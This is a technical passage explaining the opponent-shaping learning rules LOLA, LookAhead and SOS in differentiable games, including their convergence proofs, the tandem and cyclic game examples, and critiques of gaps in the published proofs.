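They presented their result as contradicting an earlier belief, held by Letcher among others, that LOLA loses stable fixed points because it is inconsistent. This is a little unfair to Letcher's thesis. He did write that the failure stems partly from assuming a naive opponent, but he also warned that the instant-reply assumption would still cause it once the players had better models of each other. The later paper, which he co-authored, confirms this warning.

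### What is left of the instant-reply diagnosis

LookAhead drops the instant-reply assumption but still assumes a naive opponent, which is false in self-play, and it preserves every fixed point. Dropping the instant-reply assumption is therefore enough to keep the players at stable fixed points, whereas correcting what they assume about each other's learning rule was not.

That makes expecting an instant reply the better diagnosis, but the test changes two things at once. LookAhead leaves the reply out instead of moving it to the step when it would really arrive, so it also removes all influence over the other player.

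A rider at (0.5, 0.5) who knows that the other is naive and will reply one step late still has a reason to leave the fixed point if it cares about its loss two steps from now. The trade-off from the tandem game applies here too, since a small push raises the rider's loss very little at first and lowers it much more once the other has reacted. Two such riders would both push, although each would be wrong about the other being naive. Knowing the timing therefore doesn't remove the motive for pushing, and none of these experiments separates the mistaken timing from the wish to influence the other player at all.

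Another of Letcher's variants shows that players can leave a fixed point without being arrogant. His "soft" second-order player expects the other to take a LOLA step, but treats that step as given and doesn't try to influence it. In the humility game at α = 0.05, two such players settle at about 4.99 each, just below the stable fixed point, with losses of about −0.13. Letcher reported only that the losses were slightly negative; the figures here are calculated from his formulas. Each player gives way because it expects the other to push. Neither pushes, so both are wrong again, but this time both benefit from the mistake.

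Letcher also proved, more generally, that if soft second-order players leave a Nash equilibrium, both losses fall for a small enough α, provided that the matrices of cross-derivatives linking the players are invertible. So a rule can fail to preserve fixed points without harming either player.

Chicken is a natural test for arrogance, because two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In the version that Willi and colleagues used, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves both lose 100. At high look-ahead rates, two drivers using the Taylor version of LOLA crashed, while drivers using exact LOLA or COLA swerved. Exact LOLA makes both of the false assumptions, so those assumptions can't explain the crash by themselves. The Taylor approximation must have contributed, even though it made little difference on the tandem at α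 = 0.1.

Willi and colleagues concluded that opponent shaping stays arrogant even when it is consistent, and called this a fundamental open problem. One response is to accept that players who anticipate reactions will settle somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium. In *Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff build learning rules from each player's conjecture about how the others will react, and define a separate kind of equilibrium for them. The line where the consistent riders come to rest fits this approach, since each rider's force is right given the reaction it expects, but calling the points on that line equilibria doesn't lower the riders' losses.

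A different response is to stop assuming a particular reply. Garcia Segura and colleagues criticise LOLA for considering only its immediate effect on the opponent's update. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) instead learns from experience how to influence the other's learning, so it can account for effects that arrive many steps later. When DUOS, Lee and colleagues' learned update rule, played a copy of itself in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% towards the end. A variant trained only in self-play also learned to cooperate in Chicken.

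The result in Chicken is more relevant, because a driver can gain by making the other give way. But the payoff matrix limits that gain. In the tandem game, a rider who pushes against a naive partner gains more with every step, so the incentive to push is much stronger.

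## What happens if the shaping term is removed?

LOLA fails to stay at fixed points only because of the shaping term χ, so the simplest repair is to drop it. The remaining rule, (I − αH_o)ξ, is called LookAhead. Under this rule, a player predicts the other's next step and takes that step as given when computing its own.

### Freezing the predicted step

In LOLA, the predicted step Δθ² changes as player 1 varies θ¹. A LookAhead player works out Δθ² once, at the parameters both players have now, and holds it constant while choosing θ¹. If θ̂¹ and θ̂² are those current parameters, player 1 lowers

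L¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²(θ̂¹, θ̂²))

The same first-order Taylor expansion as before then gives the gradient

∇₁L¹ + (∇₂₁L¹)ᵀΔθ²

LOLA's third term, (∇₁Δθ²)ᵀ∇₂L¹, has gone because a constant has no derivative. Stacking the players' gradients gives (I − αH_o)ξ.

In code, the freeze takes one operation, the *stop-gradient* (`detach` in PyTorch), which leaves a value unchanged but makes the software treat its derivative as zero. It also lets a program compute H_oξ without building the matrix H_o, in time proportional to the number of parameters. When Letcher timed 300 training runs on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, naive learning took about 102 seconds, LookAhead 128 and LOLA 149.

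Letcher arrived at LookAhead independently and later found that Zhang and Lesser had already proposed it in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010). They proved that players who both use it reach a Nash equilibrium from any starting point, but only in two-player games with two actions each, infinitesimal steps and a short enough prediction.

LookAhead preserves every fixed point because it multiplies the naive learners' gradient by a matrix, and that gradient is zero at a fixed point. In the tandem game, each rider's LookAhead gradient is 2(1 − 2α)(s − 1), where s is the total force, so it is zero everywhere on the line s = 1. At α = 0.1, each step removes 32% of the riders' distance from that line, compared with 40% for naive learners. LookAhead is slower because each rider leaves part of the correction to the other.

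LookAhead players can also stop somewhere that isn't a fixed point, but only if I − αH_o turns a nonzero ξ into zero, which requires 1/α to be an eigenvalue of H_o. A small enough α rules this out in any game. In the tandem game, it happens at α = 1/2, where each rider expects the other to make the entire correction, so both stay where they start. Above 1/2, each expects the other to overcorrect, so both move the wrong way.

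### Anticipation in the cyclic game

LookAhead and naive learning both preserve fixed points. LookAhead's advantage is that it also reaches fixed points that naive learners circle. The standard example is the matching-pennies game from earlier, with L¹ = xy and L² = −xy, which Letcher calls the cyclic game.

At α = 0.1, naive players who start at (1, 0) move to (1, 0.1). A LookAhead player 1 predicts the rise in y and lowers x to 0.99, because a positive x would give it a loss when y is 0.1.

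In general, ξ = (y, −x) and H_oξ = (−x, −y), so the LookAhead gradient is

(I − αH_o)ξ = (y + αx, −x + αy)

The part (y, −x) makes the players circle. The part α(x, y) points directly away from the origin, and because players move against their gradient, it pulls them in. One step takes (x, y) to

((1 − α²)x − αy, (1 − α²)y + αx)

and multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − α²)² + α² = 1 − α² + α⁴. The same calculation for all three rules gives these figures for players who start at distance 1 and use α = 0.1:

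| Rule | Squared distance multiplied by | Value at α = 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 + α² | 1.01 | 1.64 |
| LookAhead | 1 − α² + α⁴ | 0.9901 | 0.61 |
| LOLA | 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴ | 0.9704 | 0.22 |

Anticipation alone is enough to turn the outward spiral into an inward one. LOLA gets there faster because shaping doubles the pull.

LookAhead converges here for every α below 1. At α = 1 the players make quarter-turns around the origin at a constant distance, and above 1 they diverge.

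The look-ahead rate also matters. If the players predict with a rate η but move with a step size α, the multiplier becomes 1 − 2αη + α²(1 + η²), which is below 1 only when α < 2η/(1 + η²). With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01 it is about 1.008, so the players spiral outwards almost as fast as naive learners. Shrinking only the look-ahead rate would have reduced LOLA's arrogance in the tandem game, but here it prevents convergence. Zhang and Lesser avoided the problem by making the step size infinitesimal while keeping the prediction length fixed.

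### From one game to every game

Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges to stable fixed points in every differentiable game, with any number of players and without assuming convex losses, provided that H is invertible at the fixed point, α is small enough, and the players start close enough to it. The losses must also have continuous third derivatives, a mild requirement.

The proof uses Ostrowski's theorem, a standard result about applying the same map repeatedly. Here the map is the learning rule F, which takes the players' current parameters to their next ones, and a point θ̄ is fixed if F(θ̄) = θ̄. If F is continuously differentiable near a fixed point θ̄ and every eigenvalue of its derivative matrix at θ̄ has absolute value below 1, then parameters that start close enough to θ̄ converge to it at least geometrically fast.

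This is because F acts almost exactly like its derivative matrix close to θ̄. A matrix with small eigenvalues can still lengthen some vectors for a few steps, so the ordinary distance to θ̄ may rise before it falls, but there is always another measure of length under which the displacement shrinks at every step. Letcher sketches how to construct one so that, if all the eigenvalues are below some δ < 1 in absolute value, each step multiplies the new length by at most δ + 2ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small.

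For LookAhead, F(θ) = θ − α(I − αH_o)ξ(θ). Differentiating the product gives one term that contains the derivative of H_o, but this term also contains ξ, which is zero at a fixed point. The derivative of F at θ̄ is therefore

I − αG, with G = (I − αH_o)H

If G has an eigenvalue a + ib, then I − αG has the eigenvalue 1 − αa − iαb. Its absolute value is below 1 exactly when

0 < α < 2a/(a² + b²)

A positive α can satisfy this only if a is positive. A matrix is *positive stable* if all its eigenvalues have positive real parts, and the main step in the proof is showing that G is positive stable for small α. In the cyclic game, anticipation moves the eigenvalues from i and −i under naive learning to α + i and α − i.

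### Why the obvious proofs fail

A slightly different rule has a much easier proof. Letcher's "symmetric lookahead" makes each player anticipate its own next step as well as everyone else's, so its gradient is (I − αH)ξ, with the full H in place of H_o. Each eigenvalue λ = a + ib of H then becomes λ − αλ², whose real part is

a − αa² + αb²

At a stable fixed point, a is never negative. If a is positive, the whole expression is positive for small α. If a is zero, b is nonzero because H is invertible, so the remaining term, αb², is positive. The matrix is therefore positive stable in both cases.

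This argument fails for LookAhead, which uses H_o, because the eigenvectors of H_o may be unrelated to those of H. It can be repaired when there are two players with one parameter each, as in the games that Zhang and Lesser studied. If the eigenvalues of H have positive real parts, a small α keeps those real parts positive. If the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, then at a stable fixed point the diagonal of H must be zero, so H_o = H and LookAhead coincides with the symmetric rule. This proof takes four lines, compared with pages for the earlier one, but Letcher acknowledges that the result is weaker because the players must start near the fixed point and it covers stable fixed points instead of Nash equilibria.

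Showing that G is *positive definite*, meaning that uᵀGu > 0 for every nonzero vector u, would also be enough, because every positive definite matrix is positive stable. But a positive stable matrix need not be positive definite. For example, if G has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1), both its eigenvalues are 1, yet u = (1, −1) gives uᵀGu = −2.

G can fail in the same way. Letcher and colleagues give an example with four players who each control one parameter. The game's matrix H is the sum of two matrices. The first has the entry vᵢvⱼ in row i and column j, where v = (3, −1, −1, −1). The second is zero except for −1, 1 and −1 just above the diagonal and 1, −1 and 1 just below it.

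The second matrix contributes nothing to uᵀHu, because its entries cancel in pairs. The first contributes (3u₁ − u₂ − u₃ − u₄)², which is never negative, so H is positive semi-definite. H is also invertible. But for u = (1, 3, 0, 0), uᵀHu is zero, and the anticipation term makes uᵀGu = −5α. G is therefore not positive definite for any positive α, even though its eigenvalues all have positive real parts when α is small.

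### The change of basis

Letcher and colleagues rescue the proof by describing G in different coordinates. This changes uᵀGu for a given u but leaves the eigenvalues alone. Let H_d be the matrix of diagonal blocks of H, so that H_o = H − H_d. Then

G = (I + αH_d)H − αH²

The factor I + αH_d is what gets in the way. Each block of H_d is the ordinary Hessian of one player's loss in that player's own parameters, so it is symmetric, and at a stable fixed point it is positive semi-definite. This means that I + αH_d has an invertible, symmetric square root:

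M = (I + αH_d)^(1/2)

The matrix M⁻¹GM has the same eigenvalues as G. The change of coordinates turns (I + αH_d)H into M⁻¹M²HM = MHM, and uᵀMHMu equals (Mu)ᵀH(Mu), which cannot be negative. Since M is close to the identity for small α, the term −αH² changes only by terms of order α².

The remaining step is to check that uᵀM⁻¹GMu is positive for every direction u. In directions where uᵀHu is positive, uᵀHu outweighs all the terms containing α when α is small enough.

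The harder directions are those where uᵀHu = 0. Split H into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to uᵀHu, so uᵀSu is zero too, and because S is positive semi-definite this forces Su = 0. Then Hu = Au, which is nonzero because H is invertible, and

−αuᵀH²u = α‖Au‖² > 0

The proof requires invertibility here. In the four-player example, u = (1, 3, 0, 0) gives ‖Au‖² = 19, so the change of coordinates replaces −5α with about +19α.

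The published proof has two gaps at this point, though neither affects the result. The threshold for α found so far depends on the direction u. Letcher and colleagues use a general lemma to get one threshold for all directions, but the lemma is false as stated. For example, the function (α − u)², with u between 0 and 1, meets the lemma's conditions because, for each u, it is positive for all sufficiently small α > 0. But it is zero whenever α = u, so no single threshold works for every u.

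The other gap is in the use of Ostrowski's theorem. The bound on the step size α, 2a/(a² + b²), comes from the eigenvalues of G, but G contains α. In the cyclic game a equals α, so the bound shrinks as α does.

Following the eigenvalues instead of the directions closes both gaps, because there are only finitely many eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of H with a positive real part still has one when α is small. A purely imaginary eigenvalue ib gains a real part of about αb², since H_d is symmetric and so shifts it only along the imaginary axis. The bound on the step size, 2a/(a² + b²), is then about 2α. LookAhead's step size is α, so it converges, but the bound is only about twice the step size. For the same reason, the look-ahead rate in the cyclic game had to be more than about half the step size.

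LookAhead also avoids strict saddles. For small α, the same matrix G is close enough to H to keep an eigenvalue with a negative real part there, and Letcher and colleagues prove that players starting at random near such a point almost never converge to it. When both players have the loss xy, each LookAhead step at α = 0.1 multiplies the gap x − y by 1.11, compared with 1.10 for naive learning and 1.12 for LOLA. The convergence proof also carries over to SOS, which behaves like LookAhead close to a fixed point.

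### How small does the step have to be?

The proof shows that a small enough α exists but gives no usable formula for it, so Letcher estimated it numerically. He generated a million random matrices H, all invertible and positive semi-definite, for games with two to five players who each had one to four parameters. For each matrix, he searched for the largest threshold, up to 10, such that G is positive stable for every α below it.

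The smallest threshold Letcher found was 0.03, the median was 0.19 and the mean was 0.62. A minority of very large thresholds must account for most of the gap between the median and the mean. He concluded that a step size of about 0.1 is likely to guarantee convergence.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because the test checks only positive stability, and Ostrowski's theorem also requires α to be below 2a/(a² + b²). In the cyclic game, G has eigenvalues α ± i, whose real part is positive for every positive α, so the game would get the maximum score of 10 on Letcher's test. Yet LookAhead players diverge in it when α exceeds 1. The thresholds are therefore upper limits on the safe step size. Some are below 0.1, but Letcher doesn't report how many.

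The thresholds also depend on the scale of the losses. Multiplying every loss by 10 makes H ten times larger and the threshold ten times smaller. Letcher built his matrices from random numbers between −1 and 1, and the Hessian of a real game may have much larger or smaller entries.

In Letcher's 300 runs of iterated matching pennies with a step size of α = 1, pairs of LookAhead players reached the equilibrium 96.1% of the time. LOLA pairs always reached it and naive pairs never did. Letcher suggests that the step size may have been too large for LookAhead to converge in every run.

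### What LookAhead gives up

Dropping χ also removes ∇₂L¹, the effect of player 2's parameters on player 1's loss, from player 1's update. A LookAhead player still predicts its opponent's next update, but uses the prediction only to improve its own response. It doesn't account for whether the opponent's update helps or hurts it, or whether it could induce a better one.

In the tandem game, a LOLA rider who starts at (0.5, 0.5) keeps lowering its loss while its naive partner's loss rises. A LookAhead rider, which lacks the shaping term, can't do this from the same point. Its gradient is zero, as is its partner's, so neither moves and both losses stay at 0. In the variant where both riders collect both bonuses, LookAhead riders, like naive ones, behave just as they do in the original game.

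LookAhead can also be slower where the players' interests are opposed, as in the cyclic game. When Letcher and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks on a mixture of Gaussians, the LookAhead generator at first covered only some of the Gaussians and jumped between them. It eventually covered them all, but very slowly, while LOLA covered them all within 8,000 iterations.

The biggest loss is cooperation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA player has a reason to reward cooperation and punish defection, because doing so makes the other player's next update more cooperative. A LookAhead player treats that update as something it can't influence, and two LookAhead players mostly defect.

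## How does SOS decide how much to shape?

To keep LOLA's cooperation without losing LookAhead's stability, Letcher and colleagues multiplied the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. They call the resulting family of rules *p-LOLA*:

ξ_p = (I − αH_o)ξ − pαχ

The SOS gradient equals LookAhead's gradient, ξ₀, at p = 0 and LOLA's at p = 1. In code, a player takes a weighted average of the opponent's predicted step, with weight p, and a copy of that step with its gradient stopped, with weight 1 − p. The average has the same value for every p, but only the original step contributes a derivative, so the shaping term is p times its size in LOLA.

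No constant p above zero repairs LOLA. At a fixed point ξ is zero, which leaves ξ_p = −pαχ, and the players still move off unless χ happens to be zero. In the tandem game they come to rest where

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 2α − 2pα)

At α = 0.1, p = 0.5 puts this total at 1.143 and makes each rider's loss 0.163 higher than under naive learning from the same start. With p = 0.1, the total is 1.026 and the increase in loss is 0.026. Lowering p further shrinks the error but makes the players behave almost exactly like LookAhead players, so p has to change during training.

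### Two simpler ways to lower p

In his thesis, Letcher first considered letting p shrink with time, for example as p = 1/t at step t. The players would begin by shaping and gradually turn into LookAhead players. He objected that any such schedule is arbitrary. With a個 schedule like this, p may fall so slowly that convergence takes too long, or so fast that the players barely shape each other. It also could not rise again if shaping became useful later in training.

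In the tandem game, p = 1/t decays too slowly. With α = 0.1, the riders' total is still about 0.0026 too high after a hundred steps, because it can't approach 1 faster than p approaches 0. LookAhead riders would be within 10⁻¹⁵ of the line by then. But the same schedule may be too fast for a game where cooperation takes hundreds of steps to develop, since p has already fallen to 0.01 by step 100.

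Letcher's other idea was to compare the opponent's predicted step with its actual step and lower p when they differed. In the tandem game, each rider would shape less once the other failed to ease off. This method responds directly to the false expectation behind arrogance, but Letcher set it aside because it still felt ad hoc.

A stronger objection to lowering p after every wrong prediction is that it could weaken shaping where it helps most. Two LOLA players also mispredict each other in the prisoner's dilemma, yet Foerster and colleagues measured the lowest losses for that pairing.

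Willi and colleagues, Letcher among them, later used the same phrase for SOS itself, calling its corrections to LOLA ad hoc.

### The algorithm line by line

SOS chooses p afresh at every step from the gradients at the players' current parameters. It has two settings besides the step size, a and b, both between 0 and 1. The players start from random parameters and repeat these lines:

1. Compute ξ, the LookAhead gradient ξ₀ = (I − αH_o)ξ and the shaping term χ.
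2. Compute the inner product ⟨−αχ, ξ₀⟩, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is zero or positive, set p₁ = 1. If it is negative, set p₁ to a‖ξ₀‖² divided by the size of the inner product, or to 1 if that is smaller.
3. If the norm ‖ξ‖ is below b, set p₂ = ‖ξ‖². Otherwise set p₂ = 1.
4. Let p be the smaller of p₁ and p₂.
5. Move the parameters: θ ← θ − α(ξ₀ − pαχ).

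Line 2 is the *alignment criterion*, and line 3 is the *norm criterion*. The players treat p in line 5 as a constant when they differentiate.

Line 2 follows the text of the paper by Letcher and colleagues. Their printed algorithm instead sets p₁ = 1 only if the inner product is strictly positive, so it divides by zero when the inner product is exactly zero. This would happen on the first step for tandem riders who start at (0, 0).

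### The alignment criterion

The inner product is positive when shaping and LookAhead push the players in broadly the same direction. There is then no conflict to settle, and p₁ = 1 allows full LOLA. When they push in opposing directions, p₁ limits the shaping so that

⟨ξ_p, ξ₀⟩ = ‖ξ₀‖² + p⟨−αχ, ξ₀⟩ ≥ (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖²

The setting a is therefore the largest share of LookAhead's progress that shaping can cancel. At a = 0.5, each SOS step goes at least half as far in LookAhead's direction as a LookAhead step would. Shaping at right angles to that direction doesn't change the inner product, so the criterion doesn't limit it.

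This rules out resting points like LOLA's in the tandem game. LOLA players stop where shaping exactly cancels LookAhead, which means αχ = ξ₀. If ξ₀ isn't zero there, the formula for p₁ gives a in any game. SOS players then keep at least the fraction 1 − a of LookAhead's step, so they continue to move.

Suppose two tandem riders have settled on LOLA's resting line at α = 0.1, with x = y = 2/3 and a total of 4/3, and then switch to SOS with a = b = 0.5. At this point, ξ is (0.667, 0.667), ξ₀ is (0.533, 0.533) and −αχ is (−0.533, −0.533). The inner product of −αχ and ξ₀ is −0.569 and ‖ξ₀‖² is 0.569, so p₁ = 0.5. The norm of ξ is 0.943, which is above b, so p₂ = 1.

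The smaller value is p = 0.5. Each rider's SOS gradient is 0.533 − 0.267 = 0.267, and each lowers their force from 0.667 to 0.640. The total falls from 1.333 to 1.28, whereas LOLA riders would have kept it at 1.333.

Repeating the calculation shows how the two criteria take turns:

| Step | x + y | p₁ | p₂ | p | Each rider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
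| 1 | 1.280 | 0.438 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.358 |
| 2 | 1.235 | 0.381 | 1 | 0.381 | 0.291 |
| 3 | 1.198 | 0.330 | 1 | 0.330 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 1.166 | 0.285 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 1.133 | 0.235 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 1.029 | 0.057 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.030 |

For the first four steps, the alignment criterion sets p, and each step removes 16% of the riders' distance from the line x + y = 1, half of LookAhead's 32%. From step 4 onwards, ‖ξ‖ is below 0.5 and the norm criterion gives the smaller value, so it sets p instead. Shaping then fades quickly, and the percentage removed per step rises towards 32%.

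### The norm criterion

The alignment criterion alone wouldn't keep players at a fixed point, because ξ₀ is zero there, which makes the inner product zero and p₁ = 1. Riders at (0.5, 0.5) would take a full LOLA step to a total of 1.08. Shaping and LookAhead would then conflict, and the cap on p would gradually bring the riders back towards the line. Riders just below the line would overshoot it in the same way.

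With the norm criterion, p₂ = ‖ξ‖² falls to zero along with ξ, so players at a fixed point stay there and players near one behave almost exactly like LookAhead players. Letcher squared the norm because the norm itself is not differentiable at zero, and the convergence proof needs a derivative there.

He couldn't prove that players converge under the alignment criterion alone, because a rule can point roughly the same way as a convergent rule without converging itself. Despite many attempts, he also couldn't construct a game in which they failed to converge. So it remains open whether players need the norm criterion to reach a fixed point, though they do need it to stay at one.

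The norm criterion doesn't work alone either. On the line where LOLA comes to rest in the tandem game, ‖ξ‖ is 0.943. With b = 0.5, the criterion would set p₂ = 1, which is full LOLA, so the riders would stay at a total of 4/3. Riders who started with a total above about 1.18 would also end up there. Letcher notes more generally that a rule can preserve every fixed point of the game and still converge to other points.

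Raising b above 0.943 would release these riders, but only because of the units used for this game's losses. Doubling every loss and halving α leaves the paths of LOLA and LookAhead players unchanged but doubles ‖ξ‖. On LOLA's resting line, ‖ξ‖ would then be 1.89, which b can't exceed because it must stay below 1. The alignment criterion doesn't have this problem, because p₁ is a ratio in which the units cancel.

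The dependence on units also matters when players use both criteria. Rescaling the losses changes the point at which SOS cuts back shaping, and so does adding parameters, since ‖ξ‖ sums over all of them. As ‖ξ‖ falls below b, p₂ drops abruptly from 1 to b². That is 0.25 for b = 0.5 but only 0.01 for b = 0.1, the value in the paper's prisoner's dilemma runs, so with a small b the norm criterion turns shaping almost completely off.

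### SOS on the tandem

Letcher and colleagues set a = b = 0.5 for the 300 tandem runs from near the origin, in which losses averaged 0 for SOS and 4/9 for LOLA. The average p fell towards zero as the SOS riders approached the line. They also report, without showing the runs, that SOS riders who start at LOLA's resting points leave them for lower losses, which agrees with the calculation above.

Most of these runs approach the line from below, where shaping helps. From a total of 0, the first four SOS steps are full LOLA steps and bring the total to 0.889, compared with 0.870 for naive learners and 0.786 for LookAhead. LOLA riders would keep shaping at full strength and overshoot the line. For SOS riders, ‖ξ‖ has dropped below 0.5, so p falls to 0.10 on the next step and 0.04 on the step after that.

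The riders' losses sum to zero everywhere on the line, so their average loss would be 0 wherever they came to rest on it. Like LOLA, SOS preserves the difference between the riders' forces, so each rider ends up with exactly the loss that naive learning would have given from the same start. The experiment therefore shows that SOS avoids the damage LOLA does in this game, but the riders gain nothing from shaping each other apart from a slightly quicker start.

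Letcher and colleagues say that SOS can't diverge in the tandem game, even from a poor starting point, because H is positive semi-definite everywhere. This holds at α = 0.1 but not for every step size. Willi and colleagues found that SOS riders, like LOLA riders, did not converge at a high look-ahead rate.

This happens because the alignment criterion requires the SOS update to have a positive inner product with the LookAhead update. Both riders make identical changes in this game, so SOS riders must move in the same direction as LookAhead riders. Above a look-ahead rate of 1/2, that direction is away from the line, so the criterion corrects LOLA only where LookAhead moves riders toward it.

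SOS also doesn't choose which fixed points the players aim for. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rule for p but changes the losses, so that each player adds a multiple c of the other's loss to its own. If both tandem riders did this with c = 1, the line of stable fixed points would move from x + y = 1 to x + y = 1/2, where the average of their original losses is lowest. SOS would then take the riders to a better outcome, but only because each rider's loss now includes the other's.

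### One p for all players

SOS computes a single p from all players' gradients. The inner products sum over every player's entries, so shaping can reverse the direction of one player's update and still pass the alignment test if the other players' entries outweigh that player's negative contribution.

This happens in Letcher's variant of matching pennies, with L¹ = xy − y and L² = −xy + x. At x = 0.6, y = −0.04 and α = 0.1, ξ₀ is (0.02, −0.604) and −αχ is (−0.04, −0.104). Player 1's two entries have opposite signs, but player 2's have the same sign and are much larger, so the inner product is positive and p₁ = 1. With b = 0.5, p₂ is also 1. The shaping term then changes player 1's gradient from 0.02 to −0.02, so player 1 moves in the opposite direction from a LookAhead player.

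Letcher anticipated the objection that a shared p doesn't suit players who each minimize their own loss. He offers a per-player version, in which player i computes pⁱ from its own settings aⁱ and bⁱ and its own entries of ξ, ξ₀ and χ. If both players use a = b = 0.5 in the example, player 2 keeps p = 1. Player 1's gradient has size 0.04, so its p drops to 0.0016 and it follows LookAhead almost exactly.

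Letcher thought this version might be more flexible, since one player can keep shaping after another has stopped. But a drawback in the example is that player 1 has practically stopped shaping while the players are still 0.6 away from the fixed point, because its own gradient is small there. In a game where players circle the solution, each player's shaping would stop every time its gradient passed through zero, which would happen repeatedly.

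He also says that SOS's guarantees carry over if one applies every argument to a single player at a time, but the proof that SOS avoids strict saddles doesn't carry over as it stands. The proofs for the shared version use the fact that p equals ‖ξ‖² everywhere close to a fixed point. In the per-player version, anticipation can cancel a player's own gradient at points arbitrarily close to the fixed point, and pⁱ can jump there. These jumps are too small to prevent convergence to a stable fixed point, but the strict-saddle proof requires a smooth update.

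Choosing a shared p takes little computation. It adds three inner products to each LOLA step, ⟨−αχ, ξ₀⟩, ⟨ξ₀, ξ₀⟩ and ⟨ξ, ξ⟩, and the time for each grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Letcher measured 167.5 seconds for SOS and 149.2 for LOLA over 300 runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma with 500 steps each, a difference of 12%. In two other repeated games the difference was 10% and 13%. These games have only ten parameters, so much of the extra time is probably fixed overhead in the code. The percentage difference should be smaller in a large network, where computing the derivatives takes most of the time.

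## What exactly is proved about SOS, and where do the guarantees stop?

Letcher and colleagues prove three results about SOS. Each holds for any settings a and b between 0 and 1, provided that the step size α is small enough:

- Players who start close enough to a stable fixed point where H is invertible converge to it.
- If the players converge at all, they converge to a fixed point of the game.
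- Players who start at random near a strict saddle almost never converge to it.

### Near a fixed point, SOS turns into LookAhead

The convergence proof has to show that shaping fades fast enough as the players approach the solution. Near the solution, the norm criterion sets p₂ = ‖ξ‖², but SOS uses the smaller of p₁ and p₂, so the proof must also show that p₁ is not smaller than p₂ there.

When shaping and LookAhead conflict, p₁ is at least the smaller of 1 and a‖ξ₀‖/‖αχ‖. Close to the fixed point, χ stays bounded and ‖ξ₀‖ is at least a constant fraction of ‖ξ‖, so p₁ shrinks no faster than ‖ξ‖. Since p₂ shrinks in proportion to ‖ξ‖², it is smaller than p₁ once the players are close enough. In the tandem game with α = 0.1 and a = 0.5, a total force of 1.01 gives p₁ = 0.0198 and p₂ = 0.0008.

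Near the fixed point, p = ‖ξ‖². Both p and its derivative, 2Hᵀξ, are zero at the fixed point, so the shaping term −pαχ contributes nothing to the derivative of the SOS update there. That derivative is (I − αH_o)H, the same as for LookAhead, and Ostrowski's theorem completes the proof as before.

SOS therefore doesn't need a smaller step size than LookAhead. Letcher notes in his thesis that the two methods can differ only in the size of the region from which players converge. A small b may shrink this region, because SOS then keeps shaping at up to full strength until the players are closer to the solution.

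### Why the players can't come to rest anywhere else

The alignment criterion guarantees ⟨ξ_p, ξ₀⟩ ≥ (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖² at every step. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

‖ξ_p‖ ≥ (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖

If SOS players converge, their steps shrink to zero, so ξ₀ = (I − αH_o)ξ must also shrink to zero. Therefore ξ = 0 at the limit, unless 1/α is an eigenvalue of H_o. Letcher and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a longer argument with two cases.

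The exception can occur in the tandem game. Two riders at (0, 0) with α = 1/2 never move under SOS, because ξ₀ and χ are both zero there, although each could lower their loss by pedalling forwards. Letcher suggests adding a tiny random amount to α, which would make this almost impossible. This works in the tandem game because H_o is the same everywhere. Where H_o varies, changing α slightly may only move the problem to a nearby point, so a small α is the safer remedy.

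This result does not say that the players converge. It leaves open the possibility that they circle for ever or run off to infinity.

### Strict saddles

Near a strict saddle, p also equals ‖ξ‖², so SOS again has the same derivative as LookAhead. H has an eigenvalue with negative real part, and for small α so does (I − αH_o)H. Each SOS step therefore increases the players' displacement from the saddle in at least one direction.

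The Stable Manifold Theorem, a standard result about applying a map repeatedly, implies that the starting points from which the players stay near the saddle forever all lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the parameter space. This surface has no volume, so a random start misses it with probability one. The set of starting points that lead onto the surface after a few steps also has no volume, because the SOS update is invertible near the saddle.

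When both losses are xy, this surface is the line x = y. Near the origin, with α = 0.1, each SOS step multiplies x + y by 0.91 and x − y by 1.11. Players who start exactly on the line therefore converge to the saddle at the origin, while all others move away from it.

The theorem covers only starting points near the saddle. Letcher and colleagues say that they could extend it to all starting points for LookAhead if H were bounded everywhere, but that extending it for SOS is harder because p is discontinuous where ‖ξ‖ = b. The theorem doesn't require H to be invertible.

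Some fixed points are neither stable nor strict saddles, and the theorems don't establish whether SOS converges to them. With L¹ = x²/2 + 4xy and L² = y²/2, H has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1). Both its eigenvalues are 1, but vᵀHv can be negative, so the origin is neither a strict saddle nor stable. SOS does converge to it, since both eigenvalues of (I − αH_o)H are also 1. Letcher pointed out this gap in his thesis, but his example, where H has rows (1, 3) and (1, 1), doesn't illustrate it. The fixed point there is a strict saddle because one eigenvalue of H is 1 − √3 ≈ −0.73.

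Avoiding a strict saddle isn't always good for the players either. Another game in the thesis has losses that simplify to L¹ = (x + 2y)²/2 and L² = (2x + y)²/2. Both losses are zero at the origin and can't be negative, so no outcome is better for either player. Yet the origin is a strict saddle. At α = 0.1, once ‖ξ‖ exceeds b, each SOS step multiplies the gap x − y by 1.08, and both losses grow without limit. This can happen because each loss contains a term in the other player's parameter alone, which doesn't affect ξ or H.

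### The tandem game falls outside the convergence theorem

Letcher and colleagues require H to be invertible, but they state this once before their theorems and don't repeat it in them. In the tandem game, every entry of H is 2, so H sends the direction (1, −1) to zero and isn't invertible at any point. Their convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply to the tandem game, which is their main example of arrogance and its repair.

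The proof fails because the SOS map has an eigenvalue of 1 along the line of stable fixed points, and Ostrowski's theorem requires all eigenvalues to be below 1 in absolute value. No point on the line can attract all nearby starting points, because the riders' updates never change x − y.

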